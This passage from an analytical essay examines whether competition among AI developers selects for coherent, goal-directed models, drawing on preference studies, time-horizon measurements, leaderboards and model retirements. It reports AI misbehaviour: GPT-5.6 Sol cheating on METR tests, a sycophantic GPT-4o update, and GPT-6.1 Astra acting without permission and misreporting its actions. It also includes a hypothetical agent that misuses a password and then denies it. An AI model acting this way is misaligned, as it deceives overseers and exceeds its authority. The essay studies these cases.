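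They then gave each outcome an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², choosing the values that best fit the model's answers:

chance of choosing *x* over *y* = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose A over B 84 percent of the time, B over C 84 percent, and A over C 98 percent. If the model usually chose A over B and B over C but also C over A, its preferences would be circular, and no set of utilities could fit its answers well.

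The fit improved as models grew. In the largest ones, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25 percent expected if coin flips decided each preference. Larger models also valued gambles more as an expected-utility maximizer would, at close to the probability-weighted average of the values of the possible results.

However, the method can hide some kinds of incoherence. A model that always picks whichever option comes first seems indifferent once the researchers average over both orders. The prompt also tells the model to answer only "A" or "B", so a model with one of Thornley's preferential gaps still has to pick one. Larger models were more decisive, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a sign of more complete preferences. A better test for gaps would improve one option slightly, such as by adding a dollar to the Fabergé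 egg, and check whether that settles the choice.

### How preferences change with the task

However, the later paper *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' preferences were fairly stable when a question was reworded but much less stable when the task changed. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues asked five models to make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no task at all. In a test where one of these models ranked countries, rewording the question made a significant difference in 10 percent of comparisons, while changing the task did so in 37 percent.

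The broad ranking of 50 outcomes stayed nearly the same from task to task, with saving lives above receiving money and receiving money above debt. But about 61 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. Exchange rates, meaning how much of one outcome is worth a given amount of another, changed even more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest.

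Differences of this size could cost a purchasing agent money if they affected its decisions. The agent might value a guaranteed delivery slot at $24.70 when answering emails and at $10 when writing a budget report. A dealer could then sell the agent the slot for $20 during the email task and buy it back for $12 during the report task. The agent would lose $8, even if its preferences were perfectly coherent within each task.

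Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, was the least. The pattern is weak because only five models were tested, but it suggests that preferences can become more coherent within one setting while varying more between settings. Trhlik and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models' own preferences changed or whether the models were predicting what each audience wanted. If they were predicting, the changes could be useful, because an agent that works for several people should value things differently for each of them.

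Serving even one customer consistently seems difficult, though. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues described a customer to six models and asked how much that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the customer indifferent between it and another.

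The two kinds of answer should agree. If a customer would pay up to $400 for one flight and $300 for another, and both cost the same, then cutting the second flight's price by $100 should make the customer indifferent between them. An answer of $40 would be inconsistent by $60. Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies that remained after averaging repeated answers, so the inconsistencies weren't just noise.

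The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the customer at any price, which may not hold for someone on a tight budget. But it can detect problems that a search for preference cycles would miss. For example, a purchasing agent can rank every flight in a consistent order and still be wrong about how much more the customer would pay for a better flight.

### Whether preferences guide behavior

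A consistent ranking also doesn't show that a model works toward the outcomes it ranks highly. Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that models act on their rankings. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time. But naming a painting takes no effort, so it is closer to another choice between outcomes than to goal-directed behavior.

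Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They ranked each model's preferences by a similar method, and the fitted rankings predicted 94 percent of the choices set aside for checking. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work was the best.

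| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51% |
| Strong request for effort against no such request | 77% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 41% |

A panel of other AI models judged the work without seeing the promises. Promising a model something it ranked highly made no detectable difference to the quality of its work. The effort requests show that the models could do better work and that the judges could notice it, but these requests also produced longer texts, which the judges tended to prefer. The result for harmful outcomes shows that a promised outcome can affect the quality of a model's work, but Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid.

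Coherent preferences in a questionnaire are therefore weak evidence of goal-directed behavior. An agent that ranks fast delivery above everything else in its answers might still try no harder to find a fast supplier than a cheap one. Competition would reward that effort, which the questionnaire doesn't measure.

The effort result also fits the finding by Everitt and colleagues that most models don't fully use their skills to pursue a goal. Repeating their test on successive models would show whether newer models use their skills more fully or are only more skilled.

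### How long a task models can finish

Models have improved most clearly at persisting through long tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model runs.

| Model | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour |
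| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (evaluated in March 2026) | At least 16 hours |

The first four figures are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and predate a March correction that lowered recent models' values by up to 20 percent. The last two are from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). In METR's January figures, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, while Anthropic later estimated that it doubled roughly every four months.

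METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound. METR also said its June 2026 figures are not robust, and cheating affects the score of one newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These problems make it unclear whether the trend has continued since the spring.

A model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds on only about half of tasks that long, so it can't be relied on for two days' work. If its chance of failing were the same for every minute of a task, it would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about five hours and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Under the same assumption, raising the horizon from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours would require cutting the failure rate per minute by a factor of about 270.

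Some of that improvement is very likely persistence, because it is hard to see how a model could finish tasks of this length without staying on course for many steps. Persistence doesn't explain all of it, though, because long tasks often contain harder steps as well as more of them. A model can fail an eight-hour programming task because it lost track of the goal or because it never understood the bug.

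The time horizon is a weaker measure of run-to-run consistency. A model that succeeds on half of its attempts at every task would reach 50 percent, and so would a model that always completes half of the tasks and always fails the rest, but only the second would be consistent from run to run.

Models can also finish longer tasks even when their errors on long tasks are mostly scatter. They do so by making fewer mistakes, and error-incoherence describes only the mistakes that remain.

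### Whether competition caused the changes

Newer models differ from older ones in size, training data and training methods, so the trends aren't enough to explain why coherence changed. One developer made all the Qwen3 models, so the comparison among them shows that size can affect coherence without any difference in competition. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models had more similar preferences, and suggested that the cause was training on much of the same data, which could happen even if there were only one developer.

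Competition may still have contributed indirectly. Agents that finish long jobs are worth more to customers, so developers have a reason to train for persistence before any rival forces them to. This selection by anticipation would raise the redesign term of the Price equation. The growth in time horizons is consistent with this explanation, but a government laboratory with no rivals could have produced the same growth if it wanted the same ability.

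Studies of released models also leave out the versions that developers rejected. If a company trained ten versions of a model and released the most persistent one, it would have selected for persistence. It would not have done so if all ten were equally persistent and it released the cheapest, but the released model could get the same persistence score in both cases.

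## What developers and customers select for

A company choosing among versions of a model can't directly observe how useful each one will be to customers, so it relies on proxies such as benchmark results or user ratings. Customers do the same when they pick whichever product tops a leaderboard. If none of these scores measures coherence, competition might raise the scores without changing how coherent the models are.

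### Incentives and the quality nobody measures

Economists have studied the same problem in human workers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't cover. Both sides could be right, because a bonus can increase total effort and also shift it toward whatever earns the bonus.

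Suppose a company's engineers can improve both how many benchmark tasks a purchasing agent finishes, which the company can measure, and how consistent the agent's preferences are, which it can't. The agent's value is the product of the hours they spend on each, so the agent is worthless if they spend no time on one of them.

| Pay | Hours on the benchmark | Hours on coherence | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
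| Fixed salary | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Salary plus a bonus for the benchmark score | 50 | 0 | 0 |

On a fixed salary, the engineers are willing to work 40 hours and divide them as the company asks. With the bonus, they work ten more hours, but time spent on coherence now costs them money, so they stop working on it. A smaller bonus would add fewer hours and still end the work on coherence. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in a case like this has no bonus.

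This result depends on two assumptions that may not hold for AI. One is that the unmeasured quality is essential. Circular preferences cost the coffee-buying agent three cents a day, so a developer that ignored them might lose very little. If so, developers would still put their effort into the benchmark, but nobody would have much reason to object.

The other assumption is that an hour spent on one quality is an hour taken from the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that rewarding the measured task makes more sense when doing it makes the unmeasured one easier. Suppose each hour on the benchmark also improved coherence as much as a quarter of an hour of direct work. The bonus would then produce an agent worth 50 × 12.5 = 625, compared with about 533 for the best split of 40 hours on a fixed salary. Ignoring its cost, the bonus is better whenever this spillover is more than a fifth of an hour.

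In the multitask model, the outcome therefore depends on whether work on the proxy hinders or helps coherence, so competition need not leave coherence alone. The model also suggests that developers can't easily escape the problem. An employer can choose to pay a fixed salary, but no one can guarantee a developer a fixed income if its customers leave for whichever competitor has the highest score.

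### What training selects

Engineers choose where to put their effort, but training can neglect a quality without anyone choosing to neglect it. In reinforcement learning, as OpenAI describes it in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely. Whatever inside the model led to those responses then has more influence on the model's later behavior.

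Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, call their version of this idea the behavioral selection model. It treats a trained model as a collection of patterns that gain or lose influence depending on whether the behavior they cause gets selected. Very different motives can do equally well. Imagine three purchasing agents that all negotiate good discounts during training:

- One wants a high rating.
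- One wants something else, and negotiates well because doing so keeps it in use.
- One has no overall aim, only a patchwork of habits that each work in a particular kind of situation.

All three get the same ratings, so the ratings can't separate them.

A patchwork can also contain contradictions. The agent may have learned to pay extra for speed on one set of tasks and to spend as little as possible on another. Both habits earn top ratings where they apply, and the contradiction doesn't lower the agent's ratings until a task involves both. Training therefore discourages only the contradictions that its tasks expose. This would explain why Trhlik and colleagues found that models' preferences shift so much from one kind of task to another.

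But the behavioral selection model doesn't predict that training will produce a patchwork. A single motive that covers every situation might be simpler for a network to learn than hundreds of separate habits. Selection for good ratings doesn't determine which of the two training produces, because that depends on what networks learn easily.

### Picking the version that voters like

Chatbot Arena has been the best-known ranking of language models. Anyone can submit a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site then gives each model a strength π, using the Bradley–Terry model:

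chance that A beats B = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, A should win 75 percent of the votes between them. The formula always produces a single ranking, even if voters as a group prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The collective preferences that drive selection can therefore be incoherent without the leaderboard showing it.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers had tested many unreleased versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and could choose to publish only one version's score. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these developers, and they disclose this.

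Some of the benefit of testing many versions is luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of 17 is unsurprising. With errors of that size, the highest score among 27 identical copies would be about 20 points too high on average.

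Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, replied that every developer may test several versions and that this bias fades quickly as new votes come in after release. That is a fair answer about luck, but it doesn't cover real differences between versions, which new votes would confirm. When Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model that had both done well on Cohere's internal tests, one scored 1097 and the other 1059. A company that keeps the higher-scoring version has selected its product for whatever Arena's voters like. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's response didn't address this incentive to pick the winner and quietly drop the rest.

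The size of the effect is uncertain. Singh and colleagues report a simulated effect of about 100 points with ten versions in one passage, but about 50 points with 20 versions in another. They also couldn't see the private scores, so they don't know how Meta made its choice.

Their training experiment is better evidence of how selecting for votes affects other qualities. They trained three copies of one model for the same number of steps and varied only how much of the training data came from Arena.

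| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-style prompts | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30 percent | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70 percent | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the knowledge score barely moved. An AI model replaced the human voters, so the gain could be different with real people. Still, the result is close to what the claim about proxies predicts, which is that the measured quality rises while an unmeasured one stays roughly flat.

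Arena's votes also provide little information about how well models persist at long tasks. Singh and colleagues report that the site limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which rules out many longer jobs. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well a model performs in sustained work. According to *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), any leaderboard that relies on the Bradley–Terry model, as Arena does, is open to manipulation even if its organizers are impartial.

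### Training for approval

The clearest case of a proxy going wrong in a real product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, fueled their anger, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

User approval influenced both the update's training and the decision to release it. OpenAI thinks the new reward signal, based on user feedback, probably made the model more agreeable, because the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. Before the full release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update,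 then began withdrawing it three days after the full release.

A model that agrees with whoever is using it will express inconsistent views, because it will support opposite opinions for two people who disagree. But seeking approval is itself a fairly consistent aim, and a flattering model may pursue it more reliably than an honest model pursues accuracy. Whether such a model seems coherent may therefore depend on whether an observer looks at its opinions or at the ratings users give it.

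OpenAI's staff eventually overruled the ratings, which they could do because they control releases. A company with less time or fewer testers might not have noticed the problem. It is also unclear how much the thumbs-up signal contributed, because OpenAI had combined several changes that looked fine separately.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) isolated the effect of training for an audience. They had two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, 20 simulated people chose between two messages. They then trained each model on its winning messages. In one version of the method, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought of both messages. The table shows results for that version.

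| Task and model | Gain in win rate over the untrained model | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% to 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% to 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% to 5.5% |

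False claims increased in five of the six cases, although the prompts included instructions to be truthful. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description never mentioned silicone. Real people, like the simulated customers, preferred the trained Llama model's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

The relative increases make the absolute changes sound larger than they are. The study's headline figure, a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of Qwen's posts. Unlike the table, the abstract also pairs some gains with harms that came from different models or training methods.

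Competition may not explain all of these increases. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate while winning hardly any more customers, so training on its own writing may have reduced its accuracy regardless of what the audience preferred. Training a copy on randomly chosen messages would measure this effect. Llama's posts became more accurate, perhaps because its audience happened to prefer the accurate ones. An unmeasured quality can improve or decline, depending on how it correlates with the measured one.

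### Tests that models can pass without doing the work

Coding benchmarks can be flawed too, although they look harder to game than votes because a program either passes its tests or fails. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects, and developers widely used it to advertise their models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model couldn't solve reliably. At least 59.4 percent of the audited problems were flawed, usually because the tests required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name.

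That comes to about 82 flawed problems, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark. A model that solved all the sound problems and no others would score about 84 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent. The easiest way to gain the remaining points was to have seen the answers. OpenAI found that all three models it tested, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some problems. This could have happened without deliberate cheating, since the problems come from public code that developers use for training.

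OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best score on its public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. A second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, then estimated that about 30 percent of those problems were broken too, some because their tests were so loose that an incomplete fix could pass. If that estimate is right, the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

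SWE-bench Pro matters for the conjecture because it was meant to test longer tasks. Some of the rise in scores probably reflects real persistence, but the scores don't measure how much.

Cheating can invalidate a measurement. When METR (2026) tried in June to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, its early submissions contained hidden code that would reveal the tests it had to pass.

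If METR counts these attempts as failures, as it usually does, Sol's time horizon is 11.3 hours. If it counts them as successes, the figure is over 270 hours. If it discards them, the figure is 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust.

The figures differ because the tests don't reward exactly what METR wants to measure. The lowest figure is the most relevant to persistence in honest work on long tasks. But finding a hidden test suite also takes planning and adjustment to obstacles, so the cheating is relevant to goal-directed behavior too. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also seemed to be trying to learn how a scoring program worked. Proxy measures could therefore select for a form of coherence in which systems pursue the proxy itself, across many tasks, with considerable persistence. However, a habit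 of looking for hidden tests would produce the same behavior on coding tasks as a general desire for high scores.

### When the proxy requires persistence

The best argument against the claim that selecting on proxies doesn't affect coherence is that the proxies change as customers ask for more. A model that would lose track of things after an hour can still work well for a customer who pays for one answer, but not for a customer who pays for a week's work.

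Suppose one agent has a 0.1 percent chance of going off course at each step, another has a 0.2 percent chance, and going off course once ruins the job. If customers renew agents in proportion to the jobs they finish, selection favors the first agent more strongly as jobs get longer.

| Steps in the job | Steadier agent finishes | Other agent finishes | Selection strength *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 98% | 0.01 |
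| 100 | 90% | 82% | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 14% | 0.63 |

In the two-type model, the steadier agent would need about 900 rounds to go from 1 percent to 99 percent of the population if jobs had ten steps, and about nine rounds if they had 1,000. In both cases, the agents are the same and customers keep whatever gets the job done.

Even a popular vote can select for coherent goal-directed behavior. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), people play two browser games that different AI agents built from the same brief, and vote for the better one. The voters know nothing about how the agents worked, but an agent has to plan, build and test over a very long task to produce a game worth playing. An agent that forgot its design halfway through would probably produce a worse game and lose votes.

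The rise in time horizons fits this argument, although it may have other causes. Long jobs should also select for agents with somewhat coherent preferences. An agent that spends two weeks organizing an office move makes hundreds of choices that affect one another. If it puts an early moving date ahead of cost on Monday and reverses that priority on Tuesday, it may book a van, cancel it and book it again. Such reversals waste time and money, and the customer sees both on the bill.

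However, longer jobs are harder to check. A customer can read a one-page answer, but may see only the final result of a week's work. Selection then favors agents whose results look finished, whether or not they are. If the customer's test is as loose as some in SWE-bench Pro, an agent that persistently works around the test could do as well as an equally persistent agent that does the work.

### Whether coherence spreads between tasks

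An agent could be coherent within every job and still contradict itself from one job to the next. For example, it might value an hour of staff time at $50 throughout an office move, but at $10 whenever it buys coffee. Neither job would go wrong, but the office would spend too much on saving time in one and too little in the other. Its manager would have to compare the two sets of decisions to notice the inconsistency.

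Coherence could spread from one job to another. Keeping a long job consistent may require general skills, such as checking a new decision against earlier ones, and a network that learned them for office moves might use them for coffee too. In the multitask model, this would be a spillover from the measured quality to the unmeasured one. Customers might also merge the jobs. If one agent runs the whole office on a single budget, overpaying for speed in one place leaves less money elsewhere, so the contradiction affects a result the customer checks.

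Consulting earlier decisions helps only if the agent can see them, though, and many agents start each job without notes from the last one. Customers may also prefer to give different jobs to different agents. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that employers do best to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, because they can then offer the first worker strong incentives without causing the other tasks to be neglected. A company that did this with AI would have a closely scored agent for purchasing and a different one for advice on staff morale, so no single agent would have to weigh purchasing against morale.

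The little evidence available suggests that coherence stays within tasks, since the smallest of the five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested shifted its preferences least from task to task. Researchers could test this better by training some copies of one model on long jobs in a single field, such as programming, and other copies on the same amount of short work in that field. They could then compare how consistently the two groups value time, money and risk in fields that neither had trained on. If the copies trained on long jobs were more consistent there, markets for long work would be selecting for consistency across fields as well as persistence.

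### What a market can show without a comparison group

Trends in AI products can't show how much competition contributed to them, because there is no AI industry without competition to compare them with. The GPT-4o update still shows that user ratings can help carry an unwanted trait through training and testing and into a product. It doesn't show how often this happens, because outsiders hear only about cases that companies disclose or users notice. Market data can also show how developers respond to a measure. Meta's 27 private versions are good evidence that it cared about Arena, even if we know nothing about the versions themselves.

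To estimate the effect of selection, researchers need to compare something exposed to a proxy with something similar that wasn't. Singh and colleagues did this by varying the share of Arena data in otherwise identical training. Such comparisons sometimes arise in markets by accident. For example, Chatbot Arena added a separate leaderboard for Chinese in 2024, while many other languages had none. Suppose that over the following year, models' answers improved by 12 points in Chinese and by 9 points in comparable languages without a leaderboard. The leaderboard could then plausibly account for at most 3 of the 12 points, assuming that the languages would otherwise have improved at the same rate and that gains in Chinese didn't carry over to the others.

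Researchers could extend the same comparison to coherence by giving the older and newer models the same choices in each language, across several unrelated tasks, and checking whether their preferences had become more consistent. If answers improved faster in Chinese but consistency across tasks rose equally in every language, the leaderboard would have selected for better answers without selecting for coherence. This assumes that the models would have improved at the same rate in every language without the leaderboard. That would still need checking, since developers that wanted Chinese customers might have put more work into Chinese anyway.

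## How often AI models and developers are eliminated

A low leaderboard score can drive selection only if the model or its developer loses something as a result. A model can lose first place, its developer can stop selling it, or its lineage can end because nobody builds on it. Models lose first place within weeks and leave the market within a year or two, but their lineages and developers usually continue.

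### Losing the lead and leaving the market

Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single capabilities index and tracks which model has the highest score. GPT-4 held first place for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then through June 2026, 17 models took the lead, including Claude 3 Opus, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks.

Some of these changes of leader came from tiny differences in score. GPT-5, which scored 150.0, lost the lead after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, another OpenAI model, which scored 150.5. Both scores have margins of error of several points, but Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader. It says several of the leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

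Former leaders stay on sale for a long time, as these dates from Epoch AI and the developers show:

| Model | Days in the lead | Months on sale after losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 | 13 |
| o3-pro | 58 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 14 |

The last two rows assume that OpenAI shuts down both models on December 11, 2026, as planned.

According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company had retired 20 versions of Claude by early December 2026. It still ran 18 others, two of them marked for retirement. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted exactly a year and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones. In *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 message to developers, OpenAI said its shutdowns would improve reliability and make choosing a model simpler.

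Retiring models on a schedule does little to select for coherence. Anthropic promises to keep its current models available for at least a year after launch, and it makes that promise before it knows how well they will do with customers. If an erratic model and a steady one both last about 13 months, retirement contributes nothing to the selection term of the Price equation. But customers might run a million copies of the steady model in that time and only a thousand of the erratic one. Usage figures would therefore be better evidence of selection than retirement dates.

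The speed of selection also depends on which event counts as a round. In the two-type model, coherent systems with an advantage of 0.1 needed 87 rounds to grow from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent. That would take about 12 years if a round happened every seven weeks, but 94 years if one happened every 13 months.

### Retired models can return

Retiring a model doesn't necessarily eliminate it permanently. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and it hopes to make old models available again. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz writes that he has seen no other AI developer go this far. Others may still keep their old models without promising to, since storing files costs much less than running a model for customers.

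A model in storage leaves no copies, but like a seed in a seed bank, it can start again unchanged if conditions improve. If customers dropped a steady model because it was slow, its developer could bring it back once faster chips solved that problem. Selection in the market is therefore easier to reverse than extinction in nature.

When Anthropic retires a Claude model, it also directs that model's customers to another Claude model. The replacement may share data, code or training methods with the old one, so a trait can survive even if no one runs the original model again.

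### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers can also eliminate a model before customers see it. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and inaccurately described what it had done.

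The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls Astra a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. It reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which it does not name.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and a lack of persistence wasn't the model's main fault. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had improved on "laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task gets difficult. According to Mint, OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it within its authority. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off.

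If its usual supplier closed, a coffee-buying agent with the same fault might use the manager's password to order from a supplier the office hasn't approved, then deny having done so. The coffee would arrive on time. The agent's account wouldn't match its actions, but both would serve the same goal, so this wouldn't be incoherence in any of the three senses. In this case, the developer selected against a kind of goal-directed behavior that competition might have rewarded.

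OpenAI compared the model with a safety standard that a model with similar faults can still pass. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra, the version already on the market, more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations. OpenAI had released it anyway, with restrictions on its most dangerous abilities.

The decision also doesn't seem to have ended a lineage. OpenAI sells GPT-6.1 Sol, from the same generation, and recommends it as a replacement for GPT-5. On November 17, seven weeks after news of the shelving, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) describes this model as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, so it's unclear whether OpenAI built it from the shelved version. If it did, the company removed a fault by redesigning the model, and the change counts toward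 the second term of the Price equation.

### How users kept GPT-4o available

Customers can also keep a model in use after its developer tries to retire it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back. According to the website LPCentre, the confusion over the removal also led OpenAI to communicate better about later retirements.

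These users were attached to a model they knew, from a family already notorious for flattery, and weren't asking for a more capable one. On Epoch AI's capability index, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Their protests kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. According to the software vendor remio, OpenAI would remove it again on February 13, 2026. Businesses can use two versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface until January 14, 2027, almost 32 months after the model first appeared. GPT-5 will have been available for 16 months. Habit probably matters here too, because, as remio points out, instructions that work well on one model can produce different results on the next and take hours to retest.

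OpenAI may also have carried the trait that users liked into later models. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* says that GPT-5 allegedly slowed growth in ChatGPT's user numbers, and that the "warmer" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 reportedly restored it. If so, users selected for a friendly manner, which has no obvious connection with coherence.

### Developers that left the race

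Far fewer developers than models have disappeared. Epoch AI's data include at least nine developers that released models in the first half of 2026: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Moonshot, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. But this list leaves out companies that gave up, so it can't show how risky the business is.

Three well-known American startups stopped competing to build the most capable models in 2024:

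- Inflection AI lost two of its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft in March, then turned to selling services to businesses.
- Adept lost its chief executive and much of its team to Amazon in June. It said that its original plan would have required it to spend a lot of its attention on raising money to train models.
- Character.AI lost its founders to Google in August and moved toward using other companies' models in its chat app.

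In each of these cases, a larger company hired the startup's key people and licensed its technology; none was a bankruptcy. Some of what each startup had learned therefore probably survived inside a competitor.

Other developers changed owner or strategy but kept releasing models. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and a new version of xAI's Grok model came out two months later. Meta released Llama 4 with open weights in 2025, but customers could use its next major model, Muse Spark, only through Meta's own service.

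If the three startups and the nine active developers were the whole field, a quarter of developers would have dropped out in three and a half years, or about 8 percent a year. That is about 20 times the rate at which states have died since 1816. But three cases chosen because they are well known can't support a precise figure, and a fuller list would include smaller companies that probably failed more often.

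With so few developers, luck also matters a lot. If each of the nine has one lineage and only one lineage is coherent, an advantage of 0.1 would raise the coherent lineage's chance of taking over from 11 percent to roughly 22 percent by Kimura's formula, so it would still lose almost four times out of five.

### Who covers the losses

Investors are the most visible buffer. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion this year and another $40 billion in 2027. Combined with the earlier forecasts that The Decoder lists, this shows how far the company has missed its targets:

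| Date of forecast | Cash burn expected for 2026 |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | $8 billion |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $17 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $25 billion |
| December 2026 | $45 billion |

Investors continued to back OpenAI as these figures rose. According to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026), OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, and by September had discussed a valuation of about $1.2 trillion. It expected to burn $278 billion in cash between 2026 and 2030 and was on track to use up the money it raised in March by 2028, so its plan depends on raising much more.

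$122 billion would last about two years and eight months at this year's rate of spending. The leader on Epoch AI's index would change about 20 times in that period if it changed every seven weeks. A developer with this much money can lose first place repeatedly, fix what went wrong and try again.

This buffer depends on what investors expect as well as how much a company loses. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) cites quarterly operating losses of $13.5 billion at OpenAI and $567 million at Anthropic. OpenAI's loss was about 24 times as large, but it told investors to expect its revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. If investors stopped believing this forecast, the buffer could disappear quickly.

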